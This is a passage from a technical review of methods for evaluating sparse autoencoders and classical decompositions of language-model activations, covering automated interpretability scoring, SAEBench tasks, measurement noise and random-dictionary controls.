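They also consider whether training on the evaluation measure makes it useless for evaluation. They argue that a good explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible, so optimising for performance directly is justified. That is a reasonable argument for the training method, but it doesn't make the loss independent evidence that the network itself uses the components.

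One independent test didn't favour the end-to-end SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along components that were inactive in the text and measured the change in the output. At an L0 of about 30, components from the purely end-to-end SAE had the smallest effect of the three types. If the training had found the directions the network is most sensitive to, we would expect them to have the largest effect. Lee and Heimersheim caution that comparing at equal L0 may not be the fairest comparison, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the network's performance at a given L0.

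### How much of the gap is easy to close

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. The combined objective is

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

where α is the ratio of the squared error to the KL divergence, recomputed for each batch so that both terms have equal weight. This short step removed 20% to 50% of the rise in cross-entropy on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at an L0 of 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time, but did worse at 20.

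A very small correction to the SAE, using matrices of rank 2, achieved more than half of the improvement. Combining several kinds of correction added little, which suggests that they all fix the same simple error. A method with good components can therefore do badly on the loss because of an error that brief training would remove. If one method in a comparison gets this extra training, the others should too, and a linear correction could be applied after PCA just as well. The effect on SAEBench's other tests was mixed, with clear gains for ReLU SAEs on some and worse results on others.

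*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) adjusts the network and leaves the SAE unchanged. Adding small trainable matrices to the network's layers removed 30% to 55% of the rise in loss. On Gemma-2-2B, this method reached a loss of 2.57 after 12 hours of training, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. But the lower loss comes from a modified network, so it doesn't measure how well the SAE describes the original one. Comparing decompositions of a given network requires keeping its weights fixed.

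All these results come from substitution at a single layer, and errors can compound when several layers use reconstructions at once. When Chen and colleagues inserted three published SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 3.55. With five it was almost 10, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. The ranking of methods can also change. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs trained on the part of an activation that a linear prediction leaves unexplained. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the loss better when several layers used reconstructions. Anyone who wants to trace a computation through several layers should therefore compare methods with reconstructions in all of those layers.

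## Automated interpretability scores

A decomposition can preserve the network's loss with components that nobody can make sense of. The obvious test is for people to read the texts on which each component is active, but a dictionary may have tens of thousands of components. Most studies therefore give the job to language models:

1. Choose the components to score.
2. Run the network on a collection of texts and record where each component is active.
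3. Show a language model some of these texts, with the active tokens marked, and have it write a short description of the component.
4. Give the description to another model, the judge, which predicts where the component is active in other texts.
5. Compare the predictions with the component's real activity.

A decomposition's automated interpretability score is the average over the chosen components. Each step involves choices, several of which favour one kind of decomposition over another.

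### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Cunningham and colleagues used simulation, a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had developed to describe neurons. They recorded each component's values on 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest values, and it wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the value on every token of ten more fragments, five with high values and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Among the first five components of one SAE, the lowest score was −0.11, for a component described as "actions performed by a subject or object". A component for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55.

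In other variants, the judge doesn't have to give a value for every token. The table uses the definitions from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which compares four of these variants.

| Variant | What the judge does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the component's value on every token | correlation with the actual values |
| Detection | decides for each text whether the component is active in it | AUC |
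| Fuzzing | sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places | AUC |
| Purity | rates from 0 to 2 how well each text fits the description | average precision, which is high if the component's strongest values fall on texts that fit |

AUC is the probability that an active example gets a higher rating than an inactive one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The variants can give the same description different scores. Suppose a component has the values 0, 0, 10 and 0 on a text of four tokens, and the judge predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0. Detection counts this as correct because the component is active somewhere in the text, but the correlation between the predicted and actual values is −0.33. Detection therefore suits components that respond to the topic of a passage, while simulation also tests whether the description identifies the right word.

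### What SAEBench's accuracy means

SAEBench uses a form of detection. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the descriptions and also acts as the judge, and the texts are 128 tokens long. For each component, the judge sees 10 random texts, the 2 with the highest values and 2 drawn with a probability proportional to the component's value. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the score as

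score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where M is the number of texts, yₘ is 1 if the component is active in text m and 0 if not, and ŷₘ is the judge's prediction. The bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers still use this protocol. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, applies it with the default settings.

Accuracy is hard to compare between decompositions because a judge can get a high score without a useful description. If none of the random texts activates the component, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 10 times out of 14. The table gives the best expected score from always giving the same answer, assuming that activity is independent across tokens.

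| Component active on | Chance of activity in a random text | Best score from a constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10,000 | 1% | 0.71 |
| 1 token in 1,000 | 12% | 0.63 |
| 1 token in 100 | 72% | 0.80 |
| every token | 100% | 1.00 |

A score of 0.80 is good for a component that is active on one token in 1,000, but a judge can get the same score by always giving the same answer if the component is active on one token in 100. A principal component would score 1.00 if any nonzero coefficient counted as activity and the judge always answered "active". Karvonen and colleagues found that PCA scored below SAEs, so either the benchmark sets a stricter threshold or the judge doesn't always answer "active". AUC avoids this problem because its chance level is 0.5 no matter how often the component is active.

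### Strong examples and typical examples

Descriptions usually come from the texts where a component has its highest values, which may not be typical. Suppose a component has a value of 10 on legal terms and, for unrelated reasons, a value of 3 or −3 on every other token. The description is "legal terms", so the judge predicts 10 on legal terms and 0 elsewhere. If half the tokens in the test are legal terms, the correlation between predicted and actual values is 0.92. If only one in 100 is, as might happen in random text, the correlation drops to 0.32. A component with a value of 10 on legal terms and exactly 0 elsewhere would score 1 in both tests.

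Testing on the strongest examples therefore favours dense decompositions such as PCA, because it leaves out most of the weak activity that the description doesn't explain. Testing only on random text has the opposite bias. Cunningham and colleagues scored each component on 640 tokens, and a word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens has only a 6% chance of appearing in a random sample of that size. If the word is missing, the test can't confirm a correct description of a component that responds only to that word.

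Cunningham and colleagues found that all methods scored much lower on random fragments alone, but the SAE still beat the alternatives, most clearly in the early layers. The random test probably underestimates sparse components, so the SAE's lead on it supports their conclusion.

### Dense and two-sided components

Scoring PCA in the same way as an SAE requires a rule for when a principal component counts as active. For both PCA and ICA, Cunningham and colleagues tried keeping only the K largest coefficients on each token, with K equal to the average L0 of an SAE for the same layer. This closed only a small part of the gap in scores between these methods and the SAE.

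This threshold also changes which components get a score. The first principal components have the largest coefficients on most tokens, so the later ones almost never pass it and may be excluded as dead. Setting a separate threshold for each component, so that each component is active as often as a typical SAE component, would keep them all. However, it would treat a large coefficient on the first component and a tiny one on the last as equally important.

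Signed coefficients cause another difficulty. Suppose a principal component has a coefficient of 5 on code, −5 on legal text, and 0 elsewhere, and that code and legal text each make up 10% of tokens. The highest values all come from code, so the description is "code". Even if the judge applies it perfectly, the correlation is only 0.75 because the description omits the negative end. Choosing examples by absolute value would mix code with legal text, and the component would appear to have two unrelated meanings. If each end gets its own description, both can score 1.

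Cunningham and colleagues set negative values to zero for two of their baselines, random directions and the residual stream's coordinates, so the scores for these baselines cover only one end of each direction. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) keep the signs of ICA coefficients and have human annotators look at both ends where necessary. For a comparison with SAEs, the simplest approach is to score the two ends as separate components, which matches the doubled width suggested earlier for PCA.

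### Which components enter the average

SAEBench samples 1,000 components that are not dead and weights their scores equally. But someone who inspects the components active on a particular token will mostly see the frequent ones. Suppose a dictionary has 900 components that are each active on one token in 1,000 and score 0.9, and 100 that are each active on one token in 10 and score 0.6. The plain average score is 0.87, but the average weighted by how often each component is active is 0.62. For full PCA, the two averages are the same because every component is active on every token.

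PCA's score also depends on where the scored components rank. If SAEBench draws its 1,000 at random from the 2,304 principal components of Gemma-2-2B, only about 28 of the first 64 will be among them, so the score will mostly describe components that fixed PCA with 64 components would discard. Scoring only the first 64 would match the reconstruction test better, but we would learn little about the full set.

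Dead components can't be scored because there are no texts from which to describe them, so the average score doesn't reflect how much of the dictionary is unusable. When Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries with twice as many components as an MLP layer has neurons, sometimes fewer than half the components were active enough to score, which left fewer usable components than neurons. Which components count as active also depends on how much text the researchers use. To find about 250 active components in 10,000 short texts, van der Ben and colleagues drew 300 candidates for an SAE on Pythia-160M but 2,000 for one on Apertus-8B, a larger model. The text collection, the random draw, the describing model and the wording together affected scores more than the SAE design did.

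### PCA, ICA and neurons

In the best-known comparison with classical methods, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) scored 150 components per method in each layer's residual stream. The SAE had twice as many components as the residual stream has dimensions. It scored far above PCA, ICA, random directions and the residual stream's own coordinates in the early layers, but only about as well as ICA in layer 4, and hardly better than the alternatives in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that components in later layers may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which was not given to the model that wrote the descriptions.

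PCA had as much training data as the SAE, and all methods went through the same scoring. The methods differed in width, but SAEs with fewer components than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so extra width doesn't explain the result. The test with K coefficients per token largely rules out L0 as an explanation too.

ICA had less favourable conditions. Because it converged slowly, Cunningham and colleagues fitted it on only about 4 million residual-stream activations. They also used a standard implementation that, according to Liu and Han, is unreliable on language-model activations. When Liu and Han tested ICA on a million GPT-2 activations per layer, an ordinary fit converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation to length 1 and allowing a few components not to converge raised this to 10. ICA was already the best of the alternatives in the 2023 comparison, so a well-fitted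 version might have come closer to the SAE or overtaken it in the later layers.

There is also a reason to expect ICA to score higher than PCA on this measure. ICA looks for directions whose coefficients are far from normally distributed, for instance near zero on most tokens and very large on a few. Cunningham and colleagues found that components with such heavy-tailed values tended to score higher, although the correlation was only about 0.2.

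Neurons have also scored below SAEs. In the MLP layers, Cunningham and colleagues found many SAE components that were easier to interpret than neurons, although a large number of SAE components were dead. Karvonen and colleagues report that published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models scored well above MLP neurons, PCA and the coordinates of the residual stream. These methods were scored with the same routine but differed in width and L0. Since SAEBench scores usually rose with width and were often higher at low L0, these differences could explain part of the SAEs' lead over PCA.

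### A more complex encoder

O'Neill and colleagues also scored the SAE, MLP and sparse-coding (LCA) encoders from their GPT-2 comparison. They drew 500 components from each encoder and had GPT-4o describe each component from its 10 strongest activations and the tokens it made more or less likely. GPT-4o then acted as the judge and saw at least five active and five inactive examples with marked tokens, as in fuzzing.

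O'Neill and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall R (the share of true cases that get a "yes"):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The median F1 was about 0.6 for both the SAE and LCA, and 0.83 for the MLP encoder. If half the examples are active, a judge that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the SAE's median. The SAE's descriptions may still be useful, because a judge that never said "yes" wrongly but found only 43% of the active examples would also score 0.6. We would need precision and recall separately to tell these cases apart.

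The three methods had the same width and training settings but differed in L0, reconstruction error, compute and the share of dead components. Scoring dead components (22% for the MLP and 11% for the SAE) as zero would lower the MLP's median to about the 36th percentile of its live components' scores, and the SAE's to about the 44th. The MLP's scores were tightly grouped, so its median would probably still be higher, but by less.

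The published significance test contains an error or an unexplained step. The Kruskal–Wallis statistic, which measures whether groups differ in rank, cannot exceed the number of scores minus one. With 1,500 components that limit is 1,499, but the reported value is 1,856. The difference in medians is still large, and it is evidence against the worry that a more complex encoder must produce components that are harder to understand. LCA's lower scores are weaker evidence because O'Neill and colleagues attribute them to poor training.

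### Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation

Semi-NMF is a version of NMF that can represent negative activations, because only the coefficients must be non-negative. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies it to MLP activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. The paper also sets all but the largest entries of each component to zero, so that each component combines a limited group of neurons.

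Their test reverses the usual order. GPT-4o-mini describes a component from the texts where its coefficient is highest, then a model writes five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. The network processes the sentences, and the researchers find the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activation in each sentence. The score is

S = log (ā_activating / ā_neutral)

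where ā is the average of these maxima over the five sentences of each kind.

In the layers tested, more than 75% of semi-NMF components had a positive score. Semi-NMF did better than SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of components, and about as well as or better than large published SAEs. However, a small difference in similarity, such as 0.31 versus 0.30, is enough for a positive score. Cosine similarity also ignores the SAE's encoder and its thresholds, so the test evaluates the directions more than the coefficients the SAE would produce.

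Neither comparison settles which method is better. The main results use 100 components, far fewer than the number of neurons in the layer, so SAEs of that size could not benefit from a large dictionary. The published SAEs had many more components and much more training data, but they decomposed the MLP's output instead of its neuron activations. The descriptions of their components apparently came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE components, while Shafran and colleagues wrote new descriptions for semi-NMF. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, systematic large-scale comparisons of semi-NMF with SAEs are still limited.

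### Components that are inactive when they should be active

Suppose a component is active on only 20% of harmful requests and on nothing else. Its examples are all harmful requests, so its description is "harmful requests", and the judge recognises the four active texts in the SAEBench test. If one text in 1,000 is a harmful request, there is about a 0.8% chance that the 10 random texts include a harmful request the component is inactive on. The component will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although its description is wrong for 80% of harmful requests.

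Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure this failure directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate a component, but no description of it, and ask for 10 similar texts. Sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate the component. To check that the new texts were similar, they had people rate 62 that had failed to activate the relevant component. The raters found 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

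The main test used an SAE with about a million components for Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 components with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. So about 6% of these high-scoring components were inactive on at least half of the texts expected to activate them. Across all components tested, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

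Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 components, depending on their L0, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The share of missed texts roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. Karvonen and colleagues' interpretability scores for the same family of SAEs rose with width, so the two measures give opposite rankings of small and large dictionaries. One likely cause of the drop in sensitivity is that specialised components absorb general ones. But even Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce such problems in large dictionaries, became less sensitive with width.

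Tian and colleagues had to leave out components with fewer than 15 examples and those that stopped responding when the texts were shortened. This removed 51% of the components at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million, so the averages describe a different share of each dictionary. Sensitivity also cannot rank an SAE against PCA unless PCA has a threshold, because a component that is active on every token has a sensitivity of 1, whatever it represents.

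A description can also fail on kinds of text that the examples didn't include. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested SAE components for Gemma-3-27B whose descriptions named a topic or meaning and that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. These components missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English, though nothing in their descriptions indicated this.

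### Interpretability and steering

People may want to understand a network's components so they can use them to control it. Steering adds a multiple of a component's direction to the activations while the network generates text, for example to make it mention cakes. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 components each, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of L0.

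The interpretability measure was the SAEBench score. For steering, a language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent its English was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

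The agreement was clearest for SAEs with few active components. The table gives τ among the 15 SAEs at each L0, and the probability of a τ at least that far from zero if the scores were unrelated.

| Approximate L0 | Kendall's τ | p |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

The average over the six rows is 0.17, lower than the overall τ, so part of the overall agreement may arise because L0 affects both scores. The result also concerns averages over whole SAEs, so we can't infer from it whether the components with better descriptions within one SAE are also better for steering.

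Many components have little effect on the output, which could weaken the correlation between interpretability and steering. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the components that, when amplified, most changed how concentrated the network's next-token predictions were. This improved steering by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation fell to about zero. According to their outline of the method, this second analysis used each SAE's steering gain from the selection, which could be unrelated to interpretability even if the final steering score were related to it.

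Methods can also compare differently on concept detection and steering. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, semi-NMF roughly matched the large published SAEs on concept detection but was clearly better at steering.

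## Benchmark tasks, random controls and noise

Benchmark tasks test a decomposition against facts about a text that researchers already know, such as its language or the profession of the person it describes. Karvonen and colleagues include four such tasks in SAEBench:

- **Sparse probing** measures how well a few components separate two kinds of text. For each of 35 yes-or-no questions, one selects the k components whose average coefficients differ most between the two kinds and trains a linear classifier on them. The score is its accuracy on new texts.
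- **RAVEL** measures how cleanly one can edit a fact. A trained mask selects coefficients to copy from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". After a successful edit, the network places Paris in Japan but still completes a sentence about the language of Paris with "French". The score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and for preserving the others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts from a classifier trained on biased data. If every doctor in the data is a man and every nurse a woman, the classifier may learn gender instead of profession. One sets the N components most associated with gender to zero and measures how far this closes the gap in accuracy to a classifier trained on balanced data. If the accuracy is 0.60 before the removal and 0.75 after it, and the balanced classifier reaches 0.90, the score is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5.
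- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses one classifier per class, for example per profession. One removes the N components that matter most to one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others'.

Better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably bring better scores on these tasks. The Matryoshka SAE preserved the network's loss less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, yet at the usual L0 values it scored best on all four tasks. ReLU SAEs preserved the loss worst, but those with 65,000 components and an L0 above 200 had the highest accuracy in one-component probing. Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 components generally improved the loss for every design but lowered SCR for most.

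The pattern depends on the network. On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka SAE lost its advantage on SCR, perhaps because such a small network represents concepts like professions less clearly.

### How large a difference has to be

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin checked six SAEBench measures by repeating them on an unchanged SAE, comparing their scores with known SAE quality on artificial data, and tracking them through training.

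For the repetition test, Chanin scored a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 components five times, using different random seeds. The SAE stayed the same, so all the variation came from the test. Let s be the standard deviation over the five runs. Two SAEs scored once each differ reliably, at the 95% level, only if their scores are further apart than

t × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The factor √2 allows for noise in both scores, and t is 2.776, the critical value of Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. In the table, N is the number of components removed.

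| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 tasks, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

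For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. A later version of sparse probing in SAEBench, with 113 tasks, is far less noisy than the original.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Under Chanin's formula, the threshold is about 2.3 s with three runs per SAE and 1.5 s with five. The paper gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which seem to be miscalculations.

Training also adds noise. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with four values of one setting, each from three random starting points. On 9 of the 34 scores, including one-component probing, a different value scored best in each of the three sets of runs. Only seven scores showed differences between the four values that were clearly larger than chance would produce, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

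Different measures also rank SAEs differently. Chanin compared the rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average ρ between measures was 0.44 for four very different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with 50 and 100 active components) and 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. With only four SAEs, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8, so the correlation for any single pair of measures means little. The averages cover many pairs and suggest that the benchmark's measures give similar rankings only when the SAEs differ a lot.

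### Two measures that fail

A repeatable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, covering five designs and seven L0 levels. For each SAE, he paired the dictionary's components with known directions and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. A good benchmark score should rise with this average.

Sparse probing passed, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 at k = 16 for questions that involved directions the SAEs could be expected to learn. However, accuracy at detecting single directions reached a ceiling at k = 16, where almost every trained SAE scored above 99% even though the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

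TPP scores were almost uncorrelated with dictionary quality at N = 10 (−0.03). For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse when more components were removed. Even at N = 10, a perfect decomposition, with the true directions and coefficients, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

On Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP at N = 500 fell during training while squared error improved. SCR also fell at N = 10 for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text and a real network, so he could not check their scores against known SAE quality.

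The problems with SCR and TPP slightly weaken the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because these are two of the measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. But Karvonen and colleagues mainly report results for N = 20, where the problems are milder, and the Matryoshka SAEs' lead in probing and RAVEL does not depend on SCR or TPP.

### What the noise means for simpler methods

Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the coordinates of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream and got an accuracy of 0.65. The SAE in the table above reached 0.722 with one component. The difference of 0.07 is twice the smallest reliable difference, so the SAE's advantage over raw coordinates is probably real.

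In the comparison by Vafaii and colleagues described earlier, BeFOND led the Matryoshka SAE on 113 probing tasks by about 0.003 at the smallest width, which is within the test's noise, and by about 0.015 at the largest, which is well above it. The noise varies by up to a factor of about two between SAEs, so a gap close to the noise threshold needs repeated measurements.

A gap below the threshold is not evidence that two methods are equally good. If one method were truly better by 0.02 in one-component probing, a single run of the original test would usually fail to detect the difference. Fitting PCA to the same data always gives the same components, so only the SAE needs several training runs, but both methods need repeated scoring.

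### Frozen controls

Even a reliable score is hard to interpret without knowing what a random decomposition would get. Korznikov and colleagues trained three random controls alongside ordinary SAEs:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary keeps its random initial directions and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
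- With a frozen encoder, the directions used to compute the coefficients stay random, while the thresholds and the dictionary learn.

The controls were trained on the same data as the ordinary SAEs, in the same order and with the same settings. In the main experiment, both the SAEs and the controls had 73,728 components and were trained on Gemma-2-2B's layer 12 activations from 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 160, Korznikov and colleagues report that the ordinary SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.72 on one-component probing and 0.72 on RAVEL, while a control scored 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73 on the same tasks.

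These figures compare the trained SAE with the best control on each measure. The table shows each BatchTopK version separately, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
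| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No control comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder does well on probing but badly on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite. Across two SAE designs, three layers and all versions of the controls, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-component probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The trained SAE therefore does better overall, though less consistently than one would hope in a comparison with random directions.

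The interpretability scores are less certain. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 components per SAE, while Chanin's threshold of 0.016 is for 1,000. Scoring a fifth as many components makes the sampling noise about √5 times as large, which would raise the threshold to roughly 0.036. A gap of 0.03 is below that, so it could be noise.

Two of the controls also contain more information than the word "random" suggests. The frozen decoder's directions in the table were drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, and PCA uses only that covariance. When the directions were instead drawn uniformly, explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430.

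A soft-frozen component can learn a good deal. If r is its starting direction and f is any direction at right angles to r, then 0.8r + 0.6f has length 1 and satisfies the limit. The component can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept that its starting direction had nothing to do with. By comparison, among m random directions in d dimensions, the closest one to a given concept has a cosine similarity of at most about

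√(2 ln m / d)

which is 0.10 for this SAE. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a concept lying within the 0.8 limit of any component is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But editing a fact may not require such a close match.

They do have evidence that small changes are enough. With a limit of 0.95, the learnable part of a component shrinks from 0.6 to 0.31, yet the RAVEL score only fell to 0.681. They also found that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its directions had barely moved, compared with 86% at the end. They suggest that SAEs may get much of their performance by slightly adjusting random directions and learning to choose among them.

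### Which half of the SAE a test uses

A random dictionary can lower a score only if the test uses the dictionary. Chanin checked this by shuffling the dictionary of a trained SAE with 16,000 components for Gemma-2-2B, so that each component kept its coefficients but took another component's direction. He also scored an SAE with random weights and a threshold set to give the same L0. The scores come from a shortened version of the benchmark.

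| Measure | Trained | Dictionary shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing on 113 tasks, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling made no difference to probing or automated interpretability, because both use only the coefficients. The SAE with random weights scored lower on all six measures, although the TPP result is uncertain because the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029. On probing, the untrained SAE still did much better than guessing, with an accuracy of 0.74 using five components, which might otherwise look respectable.

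A frozen encoder is a more relevant control than a frozen decoder, because probing tests only the encoder, and an SAE with a frozen decoder still trains an encoder matrix of 170 million numbers. In one-component probing, the frozen encoder scored 0.638 and the trained SAE scored 0.721. That gap of 0.083 is more than twice Chanin's threshold. On automated interpretability, only about 30% of the frozen encoder's components scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

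Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a very large dictionary alone can raise probing scores, because some of its components will match a concept by chance. The frozen encoder's results give little support for this, since its 73,728 random directions scored no higher than the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from the residual stream's 2,304 coordinates.

The shuffling test also matters when comparing SAEs with simpler methods, because probing can show that an SAE's coefficients are more useful than those of ICA or k-means, but not that its dictionary is better. This distinction does not apply to PCA, whose encoder and dictionary contain the same directions.

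### Where a random dictionary clearly loses

A frozen dictionary does much worse than a trained one on reconstruction. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* includes a frozen decoder for each of its five sets of vectors. The table adds the Gemma-2-2B result for uniformly random directions, to match the Earth study. The last column, calculated from the explained variances, is the ratio of the variance left unexplained by the frozen version to that left unexplained by the trained one.

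| Activations | d | Width | L0 | Frozen decoder | Trained | Ratio of unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.775 | 0.973 | 8.3 |
| Tessera | 128 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.534 | 0.919 | 5.8 |
| MMEarth | 320 | 4,096 | 18 | 0.328 | 0.641 | 1.9 |
| MMEarth | 320 | 4,096 | 84 | 0.639 | 0.809 | 1.9 |
| Copernicus-FM | 768 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.124 | 0.874 | 7.0 |
| Copernicus-FM | 768 | 1,024 | 185 | 0.490 | 0.952 | 10.6 |
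| OlmoEarth | 768 | 4,096 | 16 | 0.153 | 0.650 | 2.4 |
| OlmoEarth | 768 | 4,096 | 185 | 0.598 | 0.870 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 0.430 | 0.852 | 3.9 |

The Earth study appears to contradict Korznikov and colleagues, who describe their controls as matching trained SAEs. The difference in L0 (16 active components in the main Earth results, 160 in the language-model results) does not seem to explain this, because a higher L0 does not remove the trained SAE's advantage. In the three cases tested at two L0 values, the frozen decoder explains far more variance at the higher value, but the ratio of its unexplained variance to the trained SAE's stays the same or rises.

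Dictionary width is also an unlikely explanation, although neither study varied it alone for the controls. By the formula above, the best match from a random dictionary improves only with the square root of ln m. Widening the Gemma dictionary from 4d to 32d would raise the best match's cosine similarity from 0.09 to 0.10. The number of dimensions matters far more. In AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, the best of 1,024 random directions can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.47 with any target, compared with 0.13 in the 768 dimensions of Copernicus-FM. This may be why the frozen decoder explains more variance than fixed PCA on AlphaEarth but less on the three sets with the most dimensions.

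The two studies' results differ mainly because of the task. A strictly frozen dictionary also reconstructs Gemma's activations badly, and the reconstruction score of 0.79 that Korznikov and colleagues report is for the soft-frozen control. In the Earth study, the frozen decoder does as well as trained SAEs on measures that don't involve reconstruction. One of these counts how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each component can detect. On AlphaEarth, 88% of the Matryoshka SAE's components and 89% of the frozen decoder's detected at most one group, while the median for raw dimensions was 12.

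This score mostly reflects sparsity. A component counts as detecting a concept if its AUC is at least 0.65. Suppose that a component is either on or off, and is on for a fraction p of the pixels that show the concept and a fraction q of the others. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

AUC = ½ + (p − q)/2

so p must exceed q by at least 0.3. With 16 of 1,024 components active per pixel, the average component is on for only 1.6% of pixels. Most components therefore detect no group at all, whatever the dictionary contains, and 80% of the Matryoshka SAE's did not. Anyone who compared this SAE with PCA on such a count would be measuring the difference in L0.

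### SAEs trained on random networks

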